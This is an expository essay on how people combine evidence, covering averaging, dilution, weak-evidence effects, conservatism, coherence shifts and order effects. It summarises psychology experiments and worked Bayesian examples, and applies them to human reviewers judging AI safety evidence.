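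Suppose a reviewer rates results from 0 to 100, where 50 means that a result favours neither safety nor danger. Three results get 90 each and a fourth gets 60. If the reviewer averages the ratings with equal weights and no initial impression, the fourth result lowers the average from 90 to 82.5, even though it favours safety. A reviewer who used Bayes' rule might start from even odds and give the first three results a likelihood ratio of 3 each and the fourth a ratio of 1.2. The fourth result would then raise the probability that the system is safe from 96.4% to 97.0%.

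An initial impression makes averaging harder to spot. If the reviewer starts at 50 and gives that impression the weight of one item, three results of 90 raise the judgment to 70, then 77, then 80, which looks like accumulating evidence. But the fourth result still lowers the judgment, to 76, because an item raises an average only if its value is above the current average. For the same reason, repeated results of 90 can't raise the judgment above 90.

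Averaging is the right rule for some questions. If the four results were equally large samples from the same test, each estimating how often the model refuses harmful requests, their mean would be the best estimate and the 60 should lower it. Averaging is a mistake when judging the probability that a claim is true. A reviewer could read "How safe is this model, from 0 to 100?" as either kind of question, so one who averages may not be making a mistake.

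Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, compared adding with averaging in four experiments on persuasion. In the last, 123 young adults read an invented post in which a hospital group argued for an annual health check. Those who read only one strong argument, the early detection of disease, gave the check a mean rating of 3.56 out of 5. Adding three trivial arguments, such as a free video about cholesterol, lowered the mean to 3.11. Adding three moderately strong ones, such as an early warning of emotional stress, raised it to 4.07.

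Obermaier and Koch interpret the fall as averaging and the rise as adding. But the weighted average could produce both, because a moderately good item raises the average when a reader's impression so far is lower. In their first experiment, support for renovating a cultural centre was 3.49 after three weaker arguments, 3.88 after the strong one and 4.22 after all four. An average can exceed both of the separate results only if readers started below both, which is possible, but the experiment didn't measure their initial support. The weak arguments also always came first, so the experiments can't show whether they would have the same effect after a strong one.

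### Irrelevant items

If people average evidence, an irrelevant item can weaken their judgment. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average. Some learned only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned details such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had called each of these details useless for predicting grades, and in a further check most people also said the details did not suggest an average student.

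The researchers told participants to predict 3.0, roughly the university average, if they had no useful information. Predictions from those who knew only the hours of study were on average 0.575 grade points away from 3.0. With the irrelevant details added, the average distance fell to 0.315.

Tetlock and Boettger also told half the participants beforehand that they would have to discuss their judgments in a recorded interview. These participants thought about the evidence in more complex ways, but the dilution got worse. Their predictions were 0.62 from the average when they saw only the study hours, and 0.11 when they also saw the irrelevant details. Accountable participants who received evidence that really did point the other way were only slightly closer to the average, at 0.075. Participants' notes suggest that they read meaning into the irrelevant details. One decided that a student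 who had never dated anyone for more than two months was emotionally unstable and would do badly. Another took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

The same thing happened when participants estimated whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Accountability helped when the extra information was relevant, because accountable participants responded more strongly to additional reasons to expect good or bad grades. Being accountable made people use more of the file, but it didn't make them better at judging which parts mattered. Safety reviewers also have to justify their verdicts, so telling them to consider everything in a long system card could do some harm, though this extrapolates from students in groups of about 20.

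Several researchers doubt that faulty averaging explains the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the ordinary conversational rule that people mention things because they are relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details change how well a person fits a category. A tennis player with many interests seems less like the typical student who only works, while a detail that fit the type could strengthen the prediction. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also attributes the effect to what people infer from an item rather than how they combine items. In Anderson's terms, people would be making an unusual valuation and then integrating it sensibly.

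These explanations probably don't cover every case of dilution. Tetlock and Boettger point out that it also occurs with balls drawn from urns, where the correct answer is well defined. Irrelevant material may also impair judgment in a simpler way. In an experiment on visual grids, people discriminated about equally well at the two lowest proportions of irrelevant information, but less and less well as the proportion rose further (*The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*). *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, which tested novices on diamond prices and cars' fuel economy, describes a general tendency to underuse a highly valid cue when it appears beside nearly worthless ones.

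### Weak evidence that backfires

In the weak evidence effect, an item that mildly supports a claim makes people believe it less than they did before they saw any evidence. A juror might hear the prosecutor's only witness give circumstantial evidence and conclude that the defendant is probably innocent.

In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested a social explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. The researchers first asked 723 online participants which sticks each contestant would choose to show, then had the participants act as the judge.

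The crucial case was a stick one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer". Sixty-seven percent of participants had expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. In that group, the weak stick lowered belief in the contestant's claim to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other participants, belief stayed at 50.1.

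The first group's reaction is sensible. Suppose every whole-inch length from 1 to 9 is equally likely. If the 6-inch stick is a random pick, the other four should average 5 inches and the whole set 5.2, so the stick supports "longer". But if it is the contestant's longest, the other four are at most 6 inches and should average about 3.5, so the whole set should average only 4 and the stick supports "shorter".

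Barnett and colleagues compared mathematical models of both kinds of judge. A model that took each participant's expectations into account fitted best, though only slightly better than the next-best model. The researchers measured expectations but didn't manipulate them, so some other difference between the two groups might explain part of the result.

A safety reviewer should therefore ask who chose an item. If a developer picks one safety result for a launch announcement and it is mediocre, the developer may have had nothing better to report. The same result doesn't suggest this when it comes from an evaluator who publishes every test under a fixed plan. A reviewer who lowers a verdict because of the developer's result may be using the correct likelihood ratio for a selected result, while one who lowers it because of the evaluator's result is probably averaging.

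### Too little movement, and too much

People also tend to move less than Bayes' rule requires, which psychologists call conservatism. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment with two bags of chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag, draws 12 chips, replacing each before the next draw, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip has a ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red. Four reds remain, so

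$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^4 \approx 29.6$$

and the probability that this is the mostly red bag is about 97%. Most participants said about 70%.

A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%. The usual explanation is that people start from 50% and adjust too little. Noisy memory could have the same effect, because someone who sometimes misremembers which conclusion an item supported will end up closer to 50%. But 70% is also close to 67%, the share of red chips in the sample, so some participants may have just reported that share.

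Conservatism might keep a reviewer from counting overlapping results twice, but only by luck, because it also shrinks the effect of independent results. A better reviewer would discount only the overlap. Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, found that most people don't do this reliably.

In their first experiment, 336 online participants judged which of two urns some balls came from. One urn held 100 red and 20 blue balls, for example, and the other the reverse. Three, five or seven "friends" each looked at a ball in private and named the urn they thought more likely. In one condition, the friends sat behind separate doors and did not know each other's answers. In the other, each friend heard the earlier answers before giving their own. The friends always named the same urn. Participants gave a new rating after every answer, and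 finally drew a ball of their own, whose color favored the other urn.

Three friends who all say "red" provide much stronger evidence if they answer behind separate doors than if they answer in turn. Assume that each friend names the likelier urn and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely. Behind separate doors, each answer has a ratio of 5, for a combined ratio of 125. If the friends answer in turn, the first answer still has a ratio of 5. The second friend says "red" after drawing a red ball, but also half the time after drawing a blue one, because the blue ball exactly cancels the first answer. The second answer therefore has a ratio of only 11/7, or about 1.6. The third friend will say "red" whatever the ball, so the third answer adds no evidence. The combined ratio is about 8.

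Xie and Hayes found that participants' beliefs shifted as more friends answered, but the shift generally did not depend on whether the friends had heard one another. A second experiment, with rewards for accuracy, gave the same result. In the third, only a minority of people said that independent evidence was more valuable, and they did give it more weight.

People who treat the two conditions alike could be overcounting connected sources, which would make a reviewer overconfident, or underweighting independent ones, which would make a reviewer too doubtful. People do notice obvious repetition. Xie and Hayes cite earlier work in which hearing about the same mistake at work several times did not further damage a colleague's reputation. So a reviewer would probably notice the same benchmark score in three documents, but might miss the overlap when an outside team writes its assessment after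 reading the developer's.

### Items that change to fit the verdict

In a coherence shift, the value a reviewer gives to items changes while they combine them, unlike in the processes described so far. As the reviewer starts to favour one conclusion, items that support it come to seem stronger and items against it weaker.

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon on how people combine evidence into a verdict. Participants first judged short, unconnected descriptions of evidence, such as an eyewitness identification. They then read a deliberately balanced court case containing the same kinds of evidence, reported which way they were leaning, and rated the evidence again. After giving a verdict, they rated it once more. At first, a person's opinion of one item barely predicted their opinion of another, but by the end their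 ratings had shifted to support their verdict. About half convicted and half acquitted, but nearly everyone reported the highest or second-highest level of confidence.

Carbone tested the same idea with 306 mock jurors and randomised both the order of the evidence and the side each item favoured. The shifts appeared again. They followed jurors' early leanings, which also affected how jurors interpreted ambiguous evidence, and jurors didn't realise that their ratings had changed. Neither asking jurors to justify their decisions nor asking them to play devil's advocate on each item reduced the shifts.

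In a second study, however, Carbone found no coherence shifts among practising public defenders. Experience may protect professionals from these shifts, or people whose job is to defend the accused may approach a case differently from jurors. Either way, results from volunteers may not carry over to professional safety reviewers.

Some of the reinterpretation is legitimate. A reviewer who knows that a model is careful in many settings has some reason to suspect that a bad red-team result came from a faulty test. The error is counting the good results twice, once on their own and again by using them to discount the bad one. In the five-item dossier used earlier, the serious red-team finding had a ratio of 1/6, and the naive final odds were 12 to 1. If the reviewer softens that ratio to 1/2 because of the good results, the odds become 36 to 1 and the probability rises from 92% to 97% without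 any new evidence.

### Auditing a train's person detector

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how people pool results about an AI system. It reports three experiments, each with 33 new participants from a university pool in Dresden. The participants were laypeople with an average age of about 28.

Each participant judged 48 sequences of ten still images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the mistakes. After a quick preview of the ten images, participants rated how well the AI had done its job on each image in turn, using a slider from 0 to 100. They then saw a replay, rated the sequence as a whole on the same scale, and explained that rating in writing.

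In every experiment, a third of the sequences had perfect highlights. The rest contained misses, where the AI failed to highlight a person, or false alarms, where it highlighted an object. A miss was "plausible" if the person was relatively hard to see or recognise, and "implausible" if the person was in plain sight.

| Experiment | AI's performance | Average of ten image ratings | Rating of whole sequence |
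|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| 1 | Plausible miss | 74.5 | 66.2 |
| 1 | Implausible miss | 69.0 | 53.9 |
| 2 | Perfect | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| 2 | Plausible miss | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| 2 | False alarm | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| 3 | Perfect | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| 3 | Plausible miss | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| 3 | Plausible miss and false alarm | 73.5 | 65.1 |

When the AI made mistakes, participants consistently rated the whole sequence below the average of their own ratings for its images. In the third experiment, the difference was 7.2 points for misses and 8.4 for misses combined with false alarms. There was almost no difference for perfect sequences, so participants weren't just rating every sequence more harshly than its images.

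A weighted average can produce such a gap if bad images count more than good ones. In a hypothetical sequence of seven images at 95 and three at 40, the plain average is 78.5. If each bad image counts double, the average falls to 69.6.

Anderson's formula also fits the ratings for combined mistakes quite well. A false alarm alone cut the rating by about 16 points in the second experiment. Subtracting that from the third experiment's 71.5 for a miss gives about 55, but the actual rating for both mistakes together was 65.1. The formula predicts 65.2 if participants started with a favourable impression, equal to their rating for perfect sequences, and gave it twice the weight of each mistake. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the weight was chosen to fit and the figures come from two groups of people. But Müller does report that many participants started from the top score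 and took points off.

Other results don't look like averaging. In the first experiment, sequences in which the AI missed someone in only two images got a mean rating of 68.9. The mean was 55.5 with three affected images, 56.1 with four to nine, and 57.8 with all ten. An average with fixed weights should keep falling as the AI misses someone in more images. Participants may have sorted the sequences into brief lapses and real failures, or the sequences with long misses may have differed in some other way.

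The missed person's location influenced ratings most. In the first experiment, participants gave a mean rating of 36.3 when the AI made a plausible miss of someone close by in the train's path, but 81.9 when the person was far away and out of the train's path. The gap was about as large in the other two experiments. Yet an instruction video had explained that the AI could not assess danger and that its only task was to detect people.

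### Is the harsher overall rating a mistake?

The right rating depends on how the train would use the detector. If one good detection in ten images is enough to make the train brake, three misses may not matter, and the sequence deserves a higher rating than its average image. Müller raises this argument, which implies that the participants were too harsh. If the train has to follow a person continuously, one lapse could ruin the whole sequence, and even the participants' ratings may have been too generous. The question "How well has the AI done its job?" doesn't specify which use is meant.

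Evaluators have good reason to give failures some extra weight. An average over images treats every image as equally important, so it can hide a rare but severe failure, as a test average can. A detector that loses someone it had already found is also unreliable in a way that no single image can show, and participants often mentioned such losses in their explanations. In the second experiment, the gap was twice as large for misses as for false alarms, as we would expect if the added weight reflects possible harm. But harm can't easily explain why participants judged ten missed images to be no worse than three.

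The effect of position is harder to defend as an answer to the question Müller asked. A person beside the train is equally hard to detect whether or not a miss would be fatal, and a developer who received these ratings might try to improve detection when the system actually needed a separate component to judge danger. The ratings do make sense as judgments of whether the train is safe. Participants seem to have answered a broad question about collisions instead of the narrow one about the detector. A safety reviewer could do the same, for example by marking down a sound capability test because the capability is frightening.

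The study's procedure could also explain the gap between the two kinds of rating. Participants always rated the whole sequence last, after the preview, ten separate ratings and a replay. The extra viewing may have made failures more prominent, and the ten earlier ratings may have changed how participants thought about the sequence. Müller could have checked this by asking some participants for the overall rating first, or for that rating alone.

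The 48 sequences also mixed several influences. Large groups of people, for instance, tended to appear in more dangerous scenes. Müller expects AI specialists and railway specialists would have given quite different ratings from these laypeople and from each other, with the AI specialists perhaps more alert to what the system could do and the railway specialists even more focused on danger.

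## How the order of evidence changes the verdict

The order in which a reviewer reads the evidence doesn't change an average with fixed weights or a product of likelihood ratios, but it often changes human verdicts. Psychologists call this order effect primacy when early items count for too much, and recency when late ones do. Researchers have found both, sometimes with quite similar mock trials. The best-known attempt to predict which will appear is the belief-adjustment model, which the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992.

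### The belief-adjustment model

The model describes a person who holds a current belief and shifts it with each new item:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

S<sub>k</sub> is the person's belief in a claim after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S<sub>k−1</sub> is the belief before that item. The term s(x<sub>k</sub>) is the value the person gives the item, R is the reference point they compare it with, and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of the adjustment.

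R depends on whether people are testing a claim or estimating a quantity. When they test a claim, such as "this model is safe for release", they treat each item as evidence for or against it. R is then 0, and item values run from −1 to 1, so any item above zero raises the belief. When they estimate a quantity, such as how well a model follows instructions, they compare each item with their estimate so far. R is then S<sub>k−1</sub>, so even a good item lowers the belief if it falls below the current estimate. This second version is a running average, as when a result of 60 lowered the average of a series of 90s.

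The weight depends on what the person already believes:

$$w_k = \alpha\,S_{k-1} \ \text{ for a bad item} \qquad w_k = \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) \ \text{ for a good item}$$

Here α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to bad and good news. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same bad item lowers a person's belief in a claim more when that belief is stronger. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

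Suppose a reviewer evaluating a safety claim starts with a belief of 0.5 and is fully sensitive to both good and bad evidence (α and β are 1). They read one good item of strength 0.6 and one bad item of equal strength.

| Order | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

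Bayes' rule gives 50% in either order. A good item that raises a belief from 50% to 80% has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the same ratio raises a belief of 20% only to 50%. The reviewer in the model instead moves from 20% to 68%, because good evidence raises their belief more when that belief is low.

A little algebra gives the gap between the two final beliefs for any pair of items. If the good item has strength g and the bad one has strength b, the gap is

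$$\alpha\,\beta\,g\,b$$

wherever the reviewer started. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. With half the sensitivity to each kind of news, the final beliefs would be 0.455 and 0.545, only 0.09 apart. The gap is also small when one of the items is weak. A strong red-team finding and a trivial benchmark gain should therefore produce little recency, while a strong finding and an equally strong clean result should produce a lot.

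In step-by-step rating, the order of items that all point the same way should not matter. Each good item closes a fixed share of the distance between the current belief and 1, and the remaining shares multiply to the same total in any order. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the model on conflicting evidence. Participants showed recency, and showed more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value. Recency also persisted after training meant to help them understand the task.

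### What the model predicts for longer and harder files

The equation describes someone who updates after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that people who rate short, simple material only at the end of the sequence anchor on their first impression and adjust once for the rest, which favours early items. When the material is complex, holding it all in mind takes too much effort, so people update as they read even if they aren't asked for running ratings, which brings back recency. In long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to respond less and less to new items, which pushes the result towards primacy.

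| Conflicting evidence | Step-by-step rating | End-of-sequence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

A system card is complex, which favours recency, but also long, which favours primacy, so the model gives no firm prediction for someone who reads the whole card. It gives a firmer prediction for someone who reads the developer's summary and then a single conflicting report from outside.

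### Beliefs that fade

Recency could also have a simpler cause if people give too little weight to what they already believed. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues tested this idea with beads in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. A computer picked a box filled mostly with blue beads or mostly with green ones, and participants saw eight beads drawn from it one at a time. They estimated the probability of each box before the first draw and after every draw, and the payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. The sequences came in mirror-image pairs that contained the same beads, with most of the informative ones early in one sequence and late in the other.

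In both of their online studies, the first with 151 participants, recent beads influenced beliefs more than earlier ones. Beads that contradicted the current belief also moved people more than beads that agreed with it. Ashinoff and colleagues describe this behaviour with a modified Bayes' rule in log odds:

$$\text{log odds after} = \omega_1 \times \text{log odds before} + \omega_2 \times \log LR$$

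A perfect reasoner has both weights at 1. If ω<sub>1</sub> is lower, the old belief shrinks at each step, and so does the influence of all the evidence behind it. In one simulation, the researchers set ω<sub>1</sub> at 0.88, which leaves the first bead with only 41% of the influence of the last after eight draws.

The same value changes the result for the invented five-item dossier from earlier, whose naive odds were 12 to 1 in favour of safety. Suppose a reviewer uses the correct ratios, with ω<sub>2</sub> at 1, but lets old beliefs fade at this rate. They finish at odds of 12.5 (a 93% probability of safety) if they read the serious red-team finding first and the other items in their usual order, but at odds of 4.0 (80%) if they read it last. A reviewer who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one would release the model only in the first case.

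Fading and contrast both produce recency when the evidence conflicts, but their effects differ when all of it agrees. If beliefs fade, a reviewer who reads a strong good result before a weak one ends up less confident than one who reads the weak result first. In the belief-adjustment model, which explains recency by contrast, the order makes no difference. Researchers could therefore distinguish between the two explanations by giving reviewers only good results, some stronger than others, and varying the order.

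Ashinoff and colleagues found some support for the idea that fading is sensible when people hold their earlier belief imprecisely, because they then have reason to trust it less than the bead in front of them. Being able to look back at the evidence did not eliminate recency in this task, where a record of the beads stayed on the screen throughout each trial. Participants may have been unsure of the judgment they had formed from the beads rather than of the beads themselves, or they may not have looked at the record.

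### Rating after every item

The belief-adjustment model gives an important role to response mode, which two experiments on a murder case tested directly. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 online participants a case summary loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions an appeal court overturned in 2003. Participants then read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with all of one side's evidence before the other's. One group gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after each piece. The other group did so only after each set of four, so even this "end-of-sequence" group made one judgment halfway through the evidence.

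Participants who rated every piece of evidence showed a clear recency effect. Their mean final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Order had no reliable effect on probabilities or verdicts in the other group. A test confirmed that the effect of order differed between the groups.

This result matches only half of Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction. Eight pieces of legal evidence count as a short, complex series, so both groups should have shown recency. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge all the evidence at once build a story to explain it, and that the order of presentation matters less in this story than how the events fit together. They also acknowledge that their case may not have been complex enough to force people to update as they read.

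In a second study, 93 people rated the first set piece by piece and then judged the whole second set at once. The final probabilities were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the recency effect occurs only when people process the recent evidence step by step. Both studies fit that conclusion, but a real difference of five points would be easy to miss with 93 people. The researchers also didn't test the reverse arrangement, in which people judge the first set all at once and the second piece by piece. Their explanation predicts a recency effect there.

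Participants also said how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not, so the researchers could calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person. The step-by-step ratings did not differ reliably from these predictions at any stage. This is puzzling, because someone who follows Bayes' rule should show no order effect. One explanation is that each prediction started from the person's own previous answer, even if that answer had moved slightly too far. The other is that people thought the same piece of evidence was stronger when it came late, so their likelihood ratios already contained the order effect. In either case, a reviewer's updates can each look reasonable even though the final verdict depends on the order of the evidence.

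When people judge a set of evidence at once, their verdict can be unaffected by order and still be inconsistent with their own estimates. In the first study's end-of-sequence group, people who read the defence evidence last gave a mean probability of guilt of 50%, although their earlier belief and likelihood estimates implied 63%. The same thing happened in the second study, where the mean was 55% and the estimates implied 70%. This may be because it is hard to judge how likely four pieces of evidence are together.

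### Judges, prosecutors and attorneys

Most participants in order experiments are students or online volunteers, and professionals might do better. For *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Each participant read six summaries of real criminal cases and rated guilt in each from 1 to 10. Every summary had one part pointing to guilt and one pointing to innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. For three of the cases, participants also rated guilt after the first part.

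All four groups leaned towards whichever part came last. The average difference between the two orders, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

| Group | Difference in final guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.21 |
| Judges | 0.14 |
| Prosecutors | 0.12 |
| Attorneys | 0.08 |

For judges, the recency effect was about 1.3 points on the original ten-point scale. The professionals appeared less susceptible than the lay people, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.073). With only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could have missed a real advantage for professionals. It still gives good reason to doubt that legal training removes the recency effect.

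The researchers delivered the summaries as paper booklets in sealed envelopes and collected them about two weeks later. Participants could read at home whenever they liked and could turn back to earlier pages. This makes the study unusually relevant to safety reviewers, but nobody knows in what order participants actually read. Participants who were careless about the instructions would probably have weakened the recency effect rather than created it. The researchers found the same effect in a supervised pilot with psychology students.

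Unlike the Polish study, which found recency, Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect when participants judged each side's evidence as a block. The main order test in the Polish study pooled cases with and without an early rating, and the effect was larger in those with one. The British case also included repeated questions about how likely the evidence would be under guilt and innocence, which may have made people think harder about both sides. The Polish researchers had chosen cases in which the two halves plainly opposed each other, and the belief-adjustment model predicts the greatest recency in such cases. Wojciechowski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a strong prosecution case met a weak defence. The mean probability of guilt was 0.72 with the defence last and 0.75 with it first, a small gap, as the model predicts when one side is weak.

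### What an interim verdict does to the next one

In the Polish study, participants' final ratings moved further towards the second part of a case when they had rated the first part than when they had only read it. For instance, rating the incriminating half, rather than only reading it, led to a lower final guilt rating after the exonerating half. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias. They found no reliable difference between the professional groups, although the strength of the bias varied with the combination of case and group.

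The belief-adjustment model offers a fairly natural explanation. Asking for an early rating splits a single overall judgment into two steps, and the contrast between them gives the later evidence more weight. A safety team that writes "very low risk" in an interim memo could therefore react more strongly to the next incident than a team that has read the same results without rating the risk.

However, in a 2016 experiment by Yearsley and Pothos, which Wojciechowski and colleagues summarise, people who made more interim judgments of a suspect's guilt or innocence were less likely to change from their initial belief. The effect depended on how often people had to answer, not on giving early or late evidence more weight.

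Pothos and colleagues explain both effects with quantum probability. They borrow its rules from physics without claiming that brains are quantum devices. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow between "innocent" and "guilty". Evidence rotates the arrow, and giving an answer moves it all the way to that answer. The probability of each answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer.

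An idealised example shows how frequent questions could slow a change of mind. Suppose the evidence turns the arrow by 90 degrees in total, all the way from "innocent" to "guilty". If the only question comes at the end, the person is certain to say "guilty". If the evidence comes in nine equal portions with a question after each, the chance of hearing "innocent" every time is

$$\left(\cos^2 10^\circ\right)^9 \approx 0.76$$

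because each answer sends the arrow back to where it began. Real people are not this tidy, and the wish to be consistent with what one has just said could explain the slowing without any arrows. The quantum account of the Evaluation Bias also needs particular assumptions about where the first half of the case leaves the arrow. The researchers found that cases with a stronger order effect tended to have a stronger Evaluation Bias, as the theory suggests, but they had only six cases and call the result preliminary.

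Interim ratings exaggerate change in one experiment and slow it in another, perhaps because the amount of evidence between judgments differs. After giving a rating, the Polish participants saw half a case that contradicted it. When contrary evidence comes in small portions, each may be too weak to overturn the last answer. If the same holds for safety reviews, a reviewer who must restate the risk level after each of twenty mildly worrying results might keep saying "low", then overreact to one dramatic incident. No one seems to have tested this with AI evaluations.

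### Gradual evidence and evidence all at once

Jennifer Whitman and Todd Woodward reported in 2011 that a body of evidence influences people more when it arrives gradually. *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, a study of 930 US residents by Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues, found the opposite. Participants stated how strongly they believed several psychological hypotheses before and after seeing the outcomes of invented studies. They changed their beliefs more when they saw all the outcomes together than one after another.

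The same evidence can lead to different verdicts, depending on whether people update their beliefs between items. Suppose a reader with full sensitivity starts at a belief of 0.5 and sees four good results, each of strength 0.3. If the reader updates after each result, as in the belief-adjustment model, the final belief is 0.88. If the reader sees all four at once and forms a single impression of strength 0.3, it is 0.65. Updating after each result produces a higher belief because the effects of the results add up, whereas a single impression averages their strengths.

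Suppose instead that readers store the results and form a belief only when asked. Readers who see the four results one at a time and remember two end at about 0.76, while readers with all four in view can use them all and reach 0.88. Schreiner and colleagues favour a similar account. They think their participants stored individual results in memory and retrieved some of them to construct an answer, rather than updating continuously.

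Which format has more influence could therefore depend on whether people state a belief after each item and whether earlier items stay in view. The subject may matter too. The US participants already had opinions about the hypotheses, and those who considered themselves more expert changed their minds less, while those with more trust in science changed them more. Even if one group changes its beliefs more than another, that doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. People often change their beliefs too little, as in the experiments on conservatism, but they can also count overlapping evidence twice, and then a format that moves them more makes the error worse.

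The US study also found an order effect. The stronger people's initial belief in a hypothesis, the more they updated when the confirming studies came after the disconfirming ones, compared with the reverse or an alternating order.

### Errors that come early or late

Experiments on people who watch an AI system make mistakes are more reassuring. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, told participants they were helping to correct an image classifier. On each blurred photograph, the system drew a box where it had supposedly found a face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide where the mistakes fell.

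In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, and the boxes were right 60% of the time. The boxes' accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Participants then answered four questions about the system's accuracy and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
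|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants' own boxes | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Perceived accuracy and trust (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The first two measures are the overlap between boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. Order had almost no effect on how well people corrected the system. The difference in their accuracy between right and wrong boxes varied slightly and inconsistently with order, which Pesenti and colleagues think may be noise. Ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ reliably either. This null result is informative because the groups were large. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that people who saw the errors late trusted the system at most about a third of a point more than those who saw them early, and perhaps slightly less.

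The only clear order effect was on agreement. People who saw most of the errors early were less likely to agree with wrong boxes on difficult images. The researchers interpret this as slight primacy, in which early failures made people more wary. But tiredness could also have contributed, because this group saw three-quarters of its wrong boxes in the first half, when everyone was fresh, while the group with late errors saw three-quarters of them in the second.

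A second experiment, with 354 people, avoids that problem. Participants first worked with a system that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They then heard that it had been updated based on users' feedback, and all of them saw the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. Agreement in that session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 respectively, and trust again did not differ reliably. Order slightly affected the accuracy of participants' corrections, but only in how that accuracy differed between right and wrong boxes. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may have reset their expectations when they heard about the update.

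Earlier experiments on AI systems had mixed results. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw correct outputs first relied too much on the system and made more mistakes themselves, while those who saw errors first underrated it. But these participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found no order effect on trust across several sessions in which people could make corrections. Checking each output may protect people from their first impressions, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

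The trust results are compatible with the recency effect found among the Polish judges because the tasks are very different. Each of the forty boxes is a small sample of the same ability, and people can keep a rough count of the failures. No single box matters much, and even the worse half contained many correct ones. A safety file may hold one alarming incident and one strong clean result, which a reader can't count up in the same way. So the classifier experiments probably apply more to someone reading a long run of transcripts from one test than to someone combining that test with everything else in the file.

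### When the order is real information

Giving the latest evidence more weight is sometimes sound reasoning. In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz asked 297 German speakers to rate 20 psychological hypotheses before and after seeing the results of 4 to 12 invented studies. The results appeared in chronological order as a row of green ticks and red crosses, and participants could look at them for as long as they liked. They still gave the latest study more weight than the earlier ones. The researchers point out that this can be a sensible rule of thumb, because scientists who run a later study may have learned from the earlier ones.

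The order in which a reviewer reads the evidence is different from the order in which events happened. The reviewer should use the test dates and the model versions tested, which are part of the evidence, but should reach the same verdict whether they read the file forwards or backwards.

The order of results matters most when the model changes between tests. Suppose a model fails one test and passes another. If the model stayed frozen, the order usually carries no information. If the developer retrained it between the tests, the later result describes the current model. In that case, an evaluator who gave "fail, then pass" and "pass, then fail" the same verdict to avoid order effects would be making a serious mistake.

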